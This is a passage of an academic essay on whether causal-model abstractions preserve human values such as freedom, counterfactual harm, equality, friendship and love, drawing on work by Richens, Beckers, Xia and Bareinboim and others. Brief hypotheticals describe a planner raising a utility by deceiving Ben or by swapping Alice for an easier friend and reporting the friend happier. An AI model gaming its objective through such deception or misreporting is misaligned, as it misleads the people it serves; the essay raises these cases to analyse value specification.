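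Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a master's power makes a servant less free only to the extent that he is likely to use it to interfere with her. Pettit replies that the servant could then make herself freer by flattering him, which seems wrong. If Carter and Kramer are right, a model can capture everything relevant to the servant's freedom by predicting how likely the master is to interfere, but if Pettit is right, it must also represent what the master could do if he turned against her.

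Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson built values that depend on what would have happened into decision theory in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017). One puzzle that motivated their work comes from Peter Diamond. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to Ann outright. But if "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are worth 1 each, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving it to Ann. Bradley and Stefánsson let an agent value combinations of what happens and what would have happened, such as "Ann gets the kidney, but Ben would have got it if the coin had landed the other way". The agent can then prefer the toss and still maximise expected value.

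This analysis is still needed even if the outcome is described in enough detail to include the fact that Ben had no chance, because that fact is itself about what would have happened. Adding it to the description doesn't explain how a causal model would supply it, or whether an abstraction would preserve it.

### Two models that agree about every intervention

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a pill and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies. U represents an unknown feature of the patient, such as a gene, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In model A, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In model B, Y = U, so the pill does nothing.

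| U | Y without the pill (both models) | Y with the pill, model A | Y with the pill, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In model A, the pill saves half the patients and kills the other half. But in both models, half of patients recover if they take the pill and half recover if they don't, so no clinical trial, however large, could distinguish between the models.

Take A as the low-level model and B as the high-level model, and let τ and ω leave everything unchanged. U is a background variable, so it isn't part of the state that τ maps. As long as X doesn't depend on U when nobody intervenes, the two models give the same distribution over X and Y for every intervention, so B is an exact transformation of A. Yet the probability that the pill turns a recovery into a death is ½ in A and 0 in B. Someone who wants to do no harm and plans with B will see no reason to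 withhold the pill.

Patients in such a model come in four types: those who always recover, those who never do, those who recover only with the pill, and those who recover only without it. A trial reveals just two facts about their proportions:

P(always) + P(only with the pill) = P(Y = 1) under do(X = 1)

P(always) + P(only without the pill) = P(Y = 1) under do(X = 0)

When both right-hand sides are ½, the share of patients whom the pill kills can be anything from 0 to ½, with Models A and B at the two extremes.

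### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the everyday idea of harm into a formula. They start from what they describe as the most widely accepted account, on which an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. To make "without it" precise, they compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. If the action led to outcome y, its harm is:

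h(a, y) = the expected value of max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here y* is the outcome the default action would have produced in the same case, and its probabilities are conditional on what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The cut-off at 0 keeps benefits to some patients from cancelling harms to others.

In the main example from Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but treatment 1 kills nobody, while 10% of the patients given treatment 2 die when they would have lived without it. They report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

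Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

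The comparative account has familiar counterexamples. If a thief takes your wallet a moment before another thief would have taken it, you are no worse off than you would have been, but the first thief has surely harmed you. Richens and colleagues point out that the same cases are a problem for theories of what it means for one event to cause another. They offer a more complicated definition of harm for cases the simple formula doesn't handle, and it depends on the path from action to outcome.

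Richens and colleagues prove that no scheme for avoiding counterfactuals, such as penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, works in every environment. They call an objective factual if it is the expected value of some function of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. By their theorem, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a strictly harmful action maximises that objective. The theorem needs only the mild assumption that, among the default action and two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the others.

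For example, suppose J favours treatment 1, and then a variant of the disease appears in which the two treatments have swapped mechanisms, so that treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. Both survival rates are still 80% and the expected value of J for each treatment is unchanged, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, although it is now the harmful one. Retraining the agent wouldn't help, because the new data look just like the old data. The theorem guarantees that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. A designer who knows that the mechanisms will stay the same can safely use an ordinary penalty.

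Ordinary caution about risk is no substitute for avoiding harm either. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

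A standard way to make the assistant cautious is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. If that multiple is 0.004, cancelling scores 80 and the clever trade scores 110 − 40 = 70. The assistant cancels, even though the trade could only have made Alice better off than leaving her investment alone. No other multiple makes it choose the trade either. An assistant that penalises harm instead of variance never lowers Alice's expected return, because losses that would have happened anyway don't count as harm.

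### What the drug data can and cannot show

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model of how much each dose reduces symptoms, based on data from several randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose slightly halves the expected harm and reduces the average effect by only 0.2%, while lowering it further cuts the harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

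These numbers depend on an assumption that the trials could not test. The equation for symptoms includes random terms, and the calculation assumes they would have been the same under the other dose. Another model could fit the trials equally well but link the outcomes under the two doses differently, as models A and B do. Richens and colleagues assume for most of the paper that the causal model is known, but they also describe how to calculate an upper bound on harm when it isn't.

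*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a rival definition based on a default level of utility. As Richens and colleagues describe it, in the simplest cases an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and they would have been better off if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the default level is 5. If a patient ends up at 6 with a treatment but would have been at 8 without it, the harm is 2 by Richens and colleagues' formula, but there is no harm under the rival definition because 6 is above the default. If a bystander does nothing and a drowning swimmer ends up at 0 instead of 10, this is harm under the rival definition, but not under the formula if doing nothing is the default action.

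Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that nobody can compute it except in simple models. It can't handle the aripiprazole model, for example, where the dose can take any value in a range. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), extends the rival definition to cover how much an action harms someone as well as whether it does. The dispute makes little difference to abstraction, because both definitions refer to what would have happened to the same person if the agent had acted differently. Models A and B therefore give different results for harm under either definition.

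Later work looks for assumptions under which data can reveal harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that require an expert to choose from a short list of possible answers, such as a doctor choosing from a list of diagnoses. Such lists can improve accuracy on average, but a list does harm if the doctor is wrong with it and would have been right without it.

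Researchers can measure this harm if they assume that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a doctor's correct choice into a wrong one. The list can then do harm only by leaving out the right diagnosis when the doctor would have found it unaided. Researchers can count those cases from doctors' unaided answers, without putting the system into use. But they can't test the assumption, because a doctor can see a case for the first time only once.

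Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption that experiments can test, which is that removing wrong answers never lowers the doctors' overall success rate on a given kind of case. This assumption gives only a range for the harm. If doctors are right alone but the list omits the right answer in 4% of cases, and they are wrong alone but the list includes it in 10%, the harm lies between 4% and 14%. A user can set a limit on average harm and have the system choose lists that stay within it. Using human predictions from two studies, Straitouri and colleagues found that such systems have to trade accuracy against harm.

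### Being able to go back

The modal tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* include instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back.

The paper defines a modal reward as a function R(s, a, T) of the state s, the action a and the environment's transition probabilities T, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on s and a. For any given T, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward does so for every T, unless the modal reward's dependence on T makes no real difference.

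A robot told to avoid places it can't get back from starts in the kitchen of a house where the cellar door locks behind anyone who goes down. A penalty for being in the cellar is enough to enforce the instruction. In a house where the door opens from both sides, the same penalty keeps the robot out of a room it could safely enter. To write the right penalty for each house, the designer would have to list every state with no way back, which defeats the purpose of an agent that learns about its surroundings on its own.

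Such instructions can make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates some dangers, a robot that learned to avoid states from which it could quickly get into trouble has a larger safety margin than one that learned only to avoid trouble. Researchers have also designed learning algorithms for particular modal tasks, mainly to discourage unwanted side effects.

Modal values of this kind are easier to carry from one model to another than harm is. Whether the robot can return to the kitchen depends on what its available actions would lead to, and an exact transformation preserves those predictions. The high-level model still needs a counterpart for each relevant action, and τ must not merge states that differ in whether the robot can return. The translated utility U∘τ misses the value only because it depends on the state and not on the model's equations. Pettit's freedom is similar,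 since a modeller can test whether the master could whip the servant by intervening to make the master hostile. Models A and B predict the same results for every intervention but still imply different conclusions about harm.

### Abstractions that preserve counterfactuals

One repair is to map the background variables as well. Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction includes a second map, τ_U, from the low-level model's outside circumstances to the high-level model's. For every circumstance u and every allowed intervention i, it requires:

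τ(low-level state in u under do(i)) = high-level state in τ_U(u) under do(ω(i))

Because u stays the same while the intervention varies, this preserves what would have happened in each particular case. It also rules out the abstraction from A to B. A patient with U = 1 in model A recovers without the pill and dies with it. No value of U in model B gives both results, so τ_U has no suitable value to which it can map U = 1.

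*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes how to build a suitable high-level model from a known low-level one. The procedure keeps the background variables and their probabilities, and rewrites the equations in terms of the merged variables. It works if any two values that τ merges have the same effect in all background circumstances. Total cholesterol fails this test, but LDL cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol can pass it. In the paper's simplified model, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and heart disease is likely only if LDL is high and HDL is low. The subtraction merges "both high" with "both low", which have the same effect.

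The procedure has limited practical use because it requires the background variables, which often represent factors that nobody has been able to observe. But a particular value may not depend on every counterfactual. Xia and Bareinboim also define consistency for a chosen query, where a query is a probability that refers to one or more interventions. The high-level model is consistent for a query if the probability it gives equals the total probability that the low-level model gives to all the results that τ merges.

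One example is a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. The high-level model merges the doses into one variable, which is 1 only if the patient took both. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug works only for them. Of the patients who took both doses, 85% recovered, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model that treats 85% as the drug's effect matches all the observations but predicts the wrong recovery rate for when everyone has to take both doses.

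Similarly, high-level models can match the low-level model on every intervention and still differ on how many patients the treatment harms. Without the full treatment, 10% of patients recover. In the low-level model, the treatment prevents recovery in 5% of all patients. The matching high-level models can give any figure from 0 to 10% for this, and only those that give 5% are consistent for harm. Xia and Bareinboim's procedure gives 5% because it keeps the background variables.

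Xia and Bareinboim prove that this gap is normal. Without further assumptions, a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one about interventions will almost never agree with it about all counterfactuals. If it does, it is essentially a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Even then, queries have to respect how the variables are grouped. If the two doses are combined into one variable, the high-level model can't represent a patient's complaint that the second dose in particular harmed her.

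Lorenz and Tull include these ideas in their general framework under the name counterfactual abstraction. Imagine running several copies of a model side by side, with a different intervention in each copy but the same background state in all of them. Let y be the result under one intervention and y* the result under another. For two copies, the condition is:

distribution of (τ(y), τ(y*)) in the low-level model = distribution of (y, y*) in the high-level model

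The interventions in the high-level copies are the translations of those in the low-level copies. Each pair lists the result without the pill, then the result with it. Model A gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability ½ each, and model B gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability ½ each. Each result on its own has the same distribution in both models, but the pairs differ.

Lorenz and Tull's condition compares only the results, so it doesn't require matching the background variables. They show that Xia and Bareinboim's consistency amounts to checking the condition for a chosen set of queries with specific values. The condition also extends translation from values that depend on single states, which U∘τ handles, to values that compare what happened with what would have happened. If H(y, y*) measures harm in the high-level model, then H(τ(y), τ(y*)) measures it in the low-level model, and its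 expected value is the same in both.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

These definitions of counterfactual agreement assume that chance enters a model only through its background variables. Given the values of those variables, the equations determine everything else, including what would have happened. Beckers shows that a coarse model may not have this form even if the detailed model beneath it does.

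Let X be a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and let Y and A both copy it. Assume that X is fundamental, so that none of its values divides into finer real possibilities. Now replace X with a coarser variable Z, which is 0 if X is at most 40 and 1 otherwise. Z doesn't determine Y, because if Z = 0, Y can be any whole number from 1 to 40.

An extra background variable W could restore determinism, so that Z and W together determine Y, but only by adding distinctions that don't exist in the world. When Z = 1, Y has 60 possible values, so W needs at least 60 values. Beckers also requires every combination of values of different variables to be possible, so all the values of W have to be possible when Z = 0. But only 40 values of X are compatible with Z = 0, so some of them would have to divide into finer possibilities, and by assumption they don't.

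Whether this happens depends on which τ the modeller chooses. If the cut were at 50 instead of 40, W could be the position of X within its half, from 1 to 50, and Y would equal W + 50Z.

If Z = 0, the probability that Y differs from 10 is 39/40, but it drops to 0 if we also learn that A = 10. Z is the common cause of Y and A, so standard causal models require Y and A to be independent given Z, and they are not. The usual response is that Z is a badly chosen variable. Beckers replies that this doesn't help without a non-circular criterion for choosing variables well.

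Beckers considers it worth trying to keep the low-level model and derive the high-level counterfactuals from it, but he sets the idea aside because a deterministic low-level model may not exist and many everyday concepts are too vague for a stable τ. There is also a technical obstacle. Suppose Y is actually 70, and we ask whether it would have been 10 if Z had been 0. Setting Z to 0 is a disjunctive intervention, meaning that it sets X to 1, or to 2, or to any other number up to 40. If all 40 are equally likely, the probability that Y would have been 10 is 1/40. If we assume the smallest possible change, X would have been 40, and the probability is 0. Neither model determines which assumption is right. Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory of counterfactuals in causal models, studied a simpler version of this problem in 2017 and concluded, according to Beckers, that any precise answer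 has to rely on ad hoc metaphysical assumptions.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* supplies probabilities of this kind by treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among low-level ones. In its insurance example, a customer's claim is approved with probability 0.9 under the expensive plan, 0.9 under the good cheap plan and 0.1 under the bad cheap plan, independently across plans. If the expensive plan is the default, a cheap plan harms a customer when it denies a claim that the expensive plan would have approved. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the good cheap plan and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the bad one. If "cheap" means either plan with equal probability, its expected harm is 0.45. For customers of a company that offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, it is about 0.23. The harm of "a cheap plan" therefore has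 no definite value without a choice of weights for the two plans.

Beckers's own proposal defines counterfactuals directly for models that contain irreducible chance. It requires the model to be causally complete, meaning it leaves out no real cause that could affect the answer. It also requires effects with common causes to be independent given those causes, so it covers the example without A but not the one with both Y and A. In effect, each setting of a variable's causes has a separate draw, independent of the others. We can learn the draw for the actual setting from what happened, but this gives us no information about the other draws.

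Beckers compares this with an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. Someone spins and fires a six-chamber gun with one bullet, and dies. The probability that they would have survived with a seven-chamber gun is 6/7, and it would be the same if they had survived with the six-chamber gun.

Now go back to the pill and suppose that U doesn't exist. Whether a patient recovers is pure chance, with probability ½ either way. Beckers doesn't work out this case, but his general formula gives the probability of recovering without the pill and dying with it:

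P(Y = 1 under do(X = 0)) × P(Y = 0 under do(X = 1)) = ½ × ½ = ¼

If U does exist and the model includes it, nothing is left to chance, and models A and B keep their values of ½ and 0. On Beckers's view, then, ¼ is correct only if there is nothing further to know, and is not a compromise for a doctor who doesn't know U.

Pearl's approach assumes that every patient belongs to one of the four types, even if nobody can find out which, so it can only place the harm somewhere from 0 to ½. Beckers objects that a patient's "type" may be a mathematical convenience with no counterpart in reality. To support the independence assumption, he proves that his results agree with those of Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern's 2024 proposal, and notes that the statistician Philip Dawid, a prominent critic of counterfactuals, suggested the same assumption in 2000.

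Independence has the awkward consequence that the doctors can lose their reason for preferring treatment 1. In a model that contains only the treatment and survival, the two treatments with 80% survival both have an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The reason returns if the model includes a variable C for whether the treatment cured the patient, and if treatment 1 affects survival only through C. When treatment 1 fails and the patient dies, C is 0, and it would also have been 0 without the treatment. By Beckers's rule, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes keep theirs, so the patient would have died anyway and the harm of treatment 1 is 0.

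Beckers could reply that the model without C was never causally complete. But both models predict the same survival rates for every choice of treatment, so no one can tell from those predictions that C is missing. Anyone who wants to use his rule to judge harm in a coarse model first needs another way to check whether the model omits a variable like C.

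## Values that depend on relations between entities

Some human values concern relations between individuals. An egalitarian minds that Ann is much richer than Ben, even if both live comfortably. Ben wants to stay friends with Ann. Someone who loves Alice would not swap her for a stranger with the same qualities.

Relations depend on individuals in different ways. Once you know what Ann and Ben each own, you know who is richer. Friendship and authority don't follow from facts about each person. For example, two sergeants can be equally old, able and stern while only one commands Ben. Love for Alice is attached to her in particular, and nobody else can replace her. An abstraction map can lose all of these values, but for different reasons.

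### Who is richer

Let a and b be Ann's and Ben's wealth in thousands of pounds, and let R be 1 if a > b and 0 otherwise. A modeller might want all three as high-level variables, so that the model represents inequality as well as wealth. Constructive abstraction doesn't allow this, because R depends on the same low-level variables as a and b. The restriction makes sense because if Ann has 5 and Ben has 3, nobody can carry out do(R = 0) without changing at least one of the amounts.

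Beckers requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible. Variables that meet this general condition are separable, so no logical relation holds between them. If Ann and Ben can each have 3 or 5, then a, b and R have eight combinations of values, but only four make sense because a and b determine R. Beckers also assumes that interventions could in principle bring about every combination, though he notes that a modeller can require separability without assuming this. He considers constructive abstraction the only kind of abstraction that can meet his conditions.

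The easy repair is to put the relation in the utility function and not among the variables. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat utilities in general this way. They imagine two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If each agent's utility were a variable in the causal graph, the two variables would be logically related, so they define utility as a function of the variables instead. An egalitarian's utility function might be:

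U(a, b) = a + b − |a − b|

This gives 6 when Ann has 5 and Ben has 3, and 8 when both have 4, so the egalitarian favours moving a thousand pounds from Ann to Ben. The host with the feuding cousins can do the same with only ten variables, one for each guest's table, even though ten guests form 45 pairs.

The repair fails if the coarse model drops the individual amounts. If τ keeps only total wealth, it maps both (5, 3) and (4, 4) to 8, although the egalitarian values them differently.

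It can also fail when the relation has to appear as a cause. Suppose Ben resents Ann for being richer. A coarse model can contain R and an equation from R to Ben's resentment, with a and b as the low-level variables for R. But if the same model has to predict whether Ann can afford an operation, it must also contain a, and the groups of low-level variables for R and a then overlap.

Sometimes something other than the related entities carries information about their relation. Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. A third neuron computes x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the sum of all three. Merging the first two neurons gives a high-level variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. This variable can appear alongside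 x₁ and x₂ because it has its own low-level variables, the two merged neurons.

The comparison can have its own low-level variables and still not work as a cause. In the high-level model, the output is x₁ if the comparison favours x₁, and otherwise x₂. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 3, but we set the two comparison neurons to the values they would have for inputs of 3 and 5. The high-level model then predicts an output of 3, but the network still outputs 5 because it uses only the sum of the two neurons' values, which hasn't changed.

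Ben's belief that Ann is richer might be what registers the relation in his case. The belief could be false, so it can vary independently of the two amounts, and it may be the real cause of his resentment. But it is a poor substitute for R in the egalitarian's utility function, because a planner could then raise the function's value by deceiving Ben.

### Replacing the individual amounts

A modeller can also include a relation in the high-level model by replacing the individual amounts a and b with their total S = a + b and their difference D = a − b. S and D contain the same information as a and b, since a = (S + D)/2 and b = (S − D)/2. If people can have debts, every combination of S and D is possible.

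Geiger and colleagues use this kind of re-expression for neural networks. Lorenz and Tull define the resulting "distributed" abstraction as an invertible change of variables followed by a constructive abstraction, and prove that the combination is always a strong abstraction. To intervene on a new variable, you translate the low-level state into the new variables, set the one you want, and translate back.

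For example, starting from (5, 3), do(D = 0) leaves the total at 8 and gives Ann and Ben 4 each. Unlike in an ordinary intervention, Ann's new wealth depends on what both of them had before. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a more general operation that turns old equations into new ones. A family of such operations behaves like ordinary interventions only if the order doesn't matter when they target different variables and the later one overrides the earlier one when they target the same variable.

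Interventions on S and D meet both conditions. But Ann's wealth can't be a variable alongside this D, because the result would depend on the order of the interventions. Starting from (5, 3), setting a to 7 and then D to 0 gives (5, 5), while the opposite order gives (7, 4).

The egalitarian's value survives the change of variables exactly, as U = S − |D|. What "make them equal" means, however, depends on which variable the modeller pairs with D:

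| Variable kept alongside D | Wealth after do(D = 0), starting from (5, 3) | Egalitarian's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | (4, 4) | 8 |
| Ann's wealth | (5, 5) | 10 |
| Ben's wealth | (3, 3) | 6 |

Philosophers call the last option levelling down because it makes Ann poorer without helping Ben. Under this utility function, the result is worth 6, the same as the original state.

Re-expression can't provide a variable for every pair in a larger group. Ten people have 45 pairwise differences in wealth, but only nine can vary independently, because the difference between Ann and Cal, for example, is the sum of the differences between Ann and Ben and between Ben and Cal.

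### Friendships that begin and end

A causal graph shows which variables can directly affect which others, and the modeller fixes its arrows in advance. But people become friends and fall out, so who affects whom can change. Ann's troubles worry Ben while they are friends, but may no longer worry him if they fall out.

The usual solution is to draw an arrow for every influence that might ever exist and add variables that switch the arrows on and off. Let F be 1 if Ann and Ben are friends, let t be the seriousness of Ann's troubles, and let w be Ben's worry:

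w = F × t

The arrow from t to w is always in the graph, but it has no effect when F = 0. For a village of 100 people, the graph has 4,950 friendship variables and 9,900 arrows from one person's troubles to another person's worry. Relational causal models can state one rule for all pairs, which makes the model much shorter to write down.

Unlike R, these friendship variables can have separate groups. If Ann and Ben's friendship consists of Ann's liking for Ben and Ben's liking for Ann, neither feeling is part of Ann's friendship with Cal. The groups overlap again in a more detailed model, because many of the same neurons in Ann's brain probably contribute to her feelings about both men. A distributed abstraction could still preserve a value placed on either friendship if some change of variables separates the two feelings.

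A coarser map can lose such values. Suppose τ keeps only the number of friendships in a group of four people. In one state, Ann is friends with Ben, and Cal is friends with Dora, so everyone has a friend. In another, Ann is friends with both Ben and Cal, and Dora has no friends. Both states contain two friendships, so τ merges them. The merged state doesn't show whether it satisfies Cal's wish to be friends with Dora in particular, or the impartial wish that nobody should be lonely.

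Relations of authority are harder to separate from one another than friendships are. Ann, a sergeant, has authority over Ben partly because other people accept that the army has the right to appoint sergeants. Those attitudes also support every other sergeant's authority, so the groups of attitudes behind each sergeant's authority overlap.

### Social categories as causes

Many philosophers think that gender and race also consist partly of relations to other people. Sally Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates in some respect (economic, political, legal or social) because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

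This makes it hard to treat such categories as causes. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. This suggests that race affected the employers' decisions, but Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that if names are part of what makes up race, a causal model can't contain race and names as separate variables. The same problem arises with R and a.

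*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) responds with two models. The low-level model contains a person's name, appearance, education, social position and so on. The high-level model contains race. Variables have to be separable only within each model. τ describes how the low-level features make up the category, so intervening on race means changing some of those features so that τ gives a different race.

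Suppose somebody wants employers not to treat applicants worse because of their race. This value carries over well if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect, but they may not. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV might affect an employer differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If the first change lowers the chance of an interview by four percentage points and the second by one, the effect of race depends on how much weight each change gets. Mossé and colleagues say that the choice of weights has to draw on an understanding of what makes discrimination wrong.

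The map also merges relations that someone may want to distinguish. Haslanger's definition covers both economic and legal subordination, so a model that contains only the resulting category can't represent the view that legal subordination is worse.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. The answer depended on what was held fixed when comparing him with a woman. The majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to, and reasoned that the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenters held fixed that he was attracted to people of his own sex, and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. This resembles the choice of which variable to pair with D, and the causal facts don't settle which comparison the law should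 use.

Some values concern τ, the map from low-level to high-level states. Mossé and colleagues discuss a child, Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask what would happen if Oona were an adult, or if childhood came with different norms. The second question requires a different τ, because the same facts about Oona would then correspond to a different high-level state. A reformer who wants to change what it means to be a child can't express this goal as a utility over high-level states while τ stays fixed. To represent it, the modeller would have to include the norms among the low-level variables.

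Interventions can accidentally change the map τ itself. If researchers flooded a city's employers with CVs from applicants named Jamal, they might change how strongly the name suggests that someone is Black. Mossé and colleagues think τ can depend on how common each feature is, and that researchers can ignore this in small experiments but perhaps not in sweeping policy changes. They set aside the deeper worry that race, class and gender might all partly constitute one another, with no more basic level to map from. They suggest treating race as an abstraction of class and gender in one context, and gender as an abstraction of race and class in another. This avoids circularity within any one map, but a value that depends on all three categories at once may still lack a suitable map.

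### Treating a group as one agent

Another kind of abstraction replaces related individuals with the group they form. Jørgensen and colleagues decide whether a group of agents counts as a single agent by testing whether treating it as one predicts the group's behaviour.

In a mechanized model, each ordinary variable has a partner that represents the rule for producing it. For a decision, this rule is the agent's strategy, which can respond to other agents' strategies and to changes in the rewards. A mechanized abstraction keeps the separate groups of variables used in constructive abstraction, and must also predict the same outcomes as the low-level model when somebody changes the rules.

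Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share the same payoff. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Each agent makes the best choice given what the other does. If both choose 1, or both choose 0, neither will switch, because an agent who switched alone would get nothing. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. The low-level model, with two agents, therefore has two solutions, while the high-level model, with a single agent, has one. So the pair doesn't count as one agent, even though their goals are identical.

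The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will respond in the best way. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as a single agent. The result therefore depends on how each agent expects the other to respond, as well as on what each wants.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model with five agents, one for each country, could predict the new pollution levels. The baseline prediction assumed that nothing had changed. When each country followed its median vote, the five-agent model's error was 89% smaller than the baseline's. The reduction was 95% under a system that gives citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly and then chooses the best level for the country as a whole. When a randomly chosen citizen decided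 for each country, the model's error was 9% larger than the baseline's.

This abstraction can preserve values about relations between countries, because each country keeps its own variable. Someone who wants no country to pollute far more than the others can compare the five levels. But the abstraction loses values about relations between citizens. If a ruler polled the citizens and always adopted the median answer, the high-level model would be the same as for a country that votes, but the citizens would depend on the ruler's goodwill, which Pettit would say makes them less free.

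The same loss occurs in a machine-learning example from Jørgensen and colleagues. An "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic tries only to predict the reward from each action. Neither aims directly at getting the reward, but a high-level model with one reward-seeking agent predicts what the pair will do. That model leaves out the critic, so it can't represent a wish for the critic to remain independent of the actor.

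Ben belongs to a family, a firm and a country, but groups in the model can't overlap, so his decisions can contribute to only one high-level agent. If the model treats all three groups as agents, it must leave his decisions out of at least two of them.

### Alice, Bob and the economy

A model that lists only Alice's qualities might misrepresent what someone who loves her values. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that your reason for loving someone is your relationship with them, such as being their friend or parent. If the reason were their good qualities, you would have just as much reason to love anyone else who had them, and more reason to love someone with better ones.

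G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude towards valuable things in general. He thought it reasonable to prefer keeping an existing valuable thing to replacing it with something somewhat better. Suppose a college owns a portrait with an artistic value of 5 and could exchange it for one with a value of 6. If the college gives the existing portrait 2 extra points for being the one it has, it will refuse this exchange but would accept a portrait with a value of 8. A map that keeps only artistic value can't represent this preference.

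The forum post *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, which can lead it away from values about particular individuals. One commenter gave the example of moving from "I like Bob and Alice" to "I like people", and argued that an ideal agent would use the broader value only to save effort. If it cared about Alice and Bob and was planning at the scale of whole countries, it might try to improve the economy, but only for their sake.

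The post's author agreed with the commenter about an agent with a perfect model of the world, but disagreed about why people often come to care about the broader value for its own sake. The commenter thought people mainly forget which of their goals were only means to other goals, while the author thought broader values appeal to people because narrower ones leave too many cases undecided.

The broader value can mislead. For example, Alice and Bob live in a town of 1,000 people. One policy raises everyone's welfare by 1. Another raises it by 2 for everyone except Alice and Bob, who each lose 5. The second policy raises average welfare by 1.986, so a planner who considers only the average would prefer it. But for someone who cares only about Alice and Bob, the first policy is worth 2 and the second is worth −10.

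If the planner has no information about how the policies affect Alice and Bob in particular, the average change is a sensible estimate for both of them. Once the planner has that information, the coarse model needs separate variables for Alice's welfare and Bob's, but it can still merge the other 998 people into one variable. This is an ordinary constructive abstraction, and it preserves the value exactly, provided the modeller can identify Alice.

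The discussion also covered what exactly people are attached to when they value something. The post's author imagined someone who values a particular gear in a machine, and who later comes to value whichever gear moves the piston. If the gear repairs itself by replacing its atoms, it is hard to say which gear is the original, but its role in the machine is still easy to define. The commenter replied that this person may only have discovered what they valued all along. Either way, someone who values the role has no objection to swapping the gear for another that does the same job.

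Friendship has the same ambiguity. "Alice's welfare" and "my friend's welfare" are the same variable while Alice is the friend. But a planner using the second description could replace Alice with someone easier to get along with and report that the friend is now happier. Kolodny's account rules this out because your reason to care comes from your particular friendship with Alice. A map consistent with his account has to include Alice's identity, whether the two of you are still friends, and probably your history together.

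A planner working for one person can easily keep separate track of the few people that person cares about. A planner for the whole town may not need a separate variable for each resident, even though nearly everyone is irreplaceable to somebody. Suppose each resident cares equally about two others, and the planner adds up all these attachments. Each person's welfare then counts once for every resident who cares about them. If exactly two residents care about each person, the sum is twice the town's total welfare, so the planner needs to track only the average. If attachments are less even, people whom more residents care about count for more, and someone whom nobody cares about counts for nothing.

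## Values over changing sets of objects

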